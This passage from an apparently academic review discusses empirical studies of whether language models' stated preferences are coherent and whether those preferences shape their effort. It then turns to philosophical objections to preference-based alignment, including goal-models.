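Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether making an outcome better makes a model choose it more often. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. Each model compared every version with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. A model passed the test for an outcome if the rate at which it chose each version never fell as the versions became more desirable.

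On average, the 16 model configurations passed 59.5% of the time, although when they compared two versions of the same outcome directly they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. Letting a model reason before answering usually helped:

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
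| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The middle-sized GPT-5.4 model did better than the largest, which counts against the claim that coherence simply grows with scale. Models did worst on outcomes about religion and personal freedom and best on those about life and species.

These results are compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that cycles are rare. A model that chooses one version over some other outcome 90% of the time, and a better version over that outcome 85% of the time, fails the test. But it still prefers both versions to that outcome, so there is no cycle. The test is lenient in one respect, since a model that ignores the improvements and always chooses at the same rate passes. That may have helped Claude Opus 4.6, whose rates varied little across the seven versions.

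### Preferences without effort

If a model wants an outcome, we might expect it to work harder to bring that outcome about. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the utility measurement on seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of new answers. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If a model's text won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

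Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the text written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, because judges preferred the text written after a direct appeal to try hard 76.8% of the time. The models also responded to some consequences. When winning would fund something harmful, judges preferred the models' text to text written with no sponsor mentioned only 40.5% of the time.

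Under Wellman and Doyle's distinction between desire and commitment, an agent can rank outcomes consistently without acting on its rankings, so this result doesn't show that the rankings are false. The models may also have doubted that the sponsor was real. But anyone who measures a model's preferences to predict its behaviour also needs evidence from behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues offer some. Their largest models named their highest-utility option in more than 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. Answering these questions still only involves choosing between outcomes, though, and takes no effort.

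### Objections to starting from preferences

Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences are the wrong place to begin. They say preferences leave out much of the meaning of human values. Someone may choose an act because it is kind or brave, and a ranking doesn't contain those concepts. They also argue that some values are incommensurable, so no single utility scale can represent them, and that rational agents need not maximise expected utility. Their last objection is that a preference order doesn't show whether the preferences are acceptable. They propose that AI systems follow standards suited to the systems' social roles and negotiated by the people affected, rather than anyone's preferences.

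Parts of this argument apply to utility functions more than to comparisons. Doyle and colleagues' logic allows incomplete orders, and a vocabulary can include "kind" if the agent and the learner understand the word in the same way. Much of the work is then in understanding the word, and comparisons help only by supplying examples. Which preferences an AI system should act on is a separate question from what an agent prefers, and no amount of data about the agent can settle it.

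*On Goal-Models*, a 2026 post by Richard Ngo, proposes thinking of a goal as a model of how the agent wants the world to be, much as a belief is part of a model of how the world is. Ngo calls utility functions "global but shallow", because they score every possible world, usually by simple features, and calls goal-models "local but deep". For example, an architect who wants to build a great cathedral has a detailed idea of how its parts should fit together, and keeps adjusting the work to bring it closer to that idea. She may not be able to say which of two mediocre cathedrals is better, or what chance of getting one she would accept in place of the other. Ngo thinks those may be the wrong questions to ask her, and describes his proposal as not yet fully formed.

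If he is right, a learner that relies on comparisons will do well near the architect's ideal and find mostly gaps or arbitrary answers elsewhere. Boutilier's best-state reading comes closest to what such a learner needs, since it describes the ideal without ranking everything that falls short. But a list of the ideal cathedral's features leaves out why they belong together. A commenter on the post compares a goal-model to a program's source code and a preference order to a table of its outputs. The table can often be worked out from the code, at least for a limited range of inputs, but many programs produce the same table. If the agent discovers that something it valued doesn't exist, a goal-model may show how to repair the goal, whereas the old comparisons only record how the agent ranked states it no longer believes are possible.
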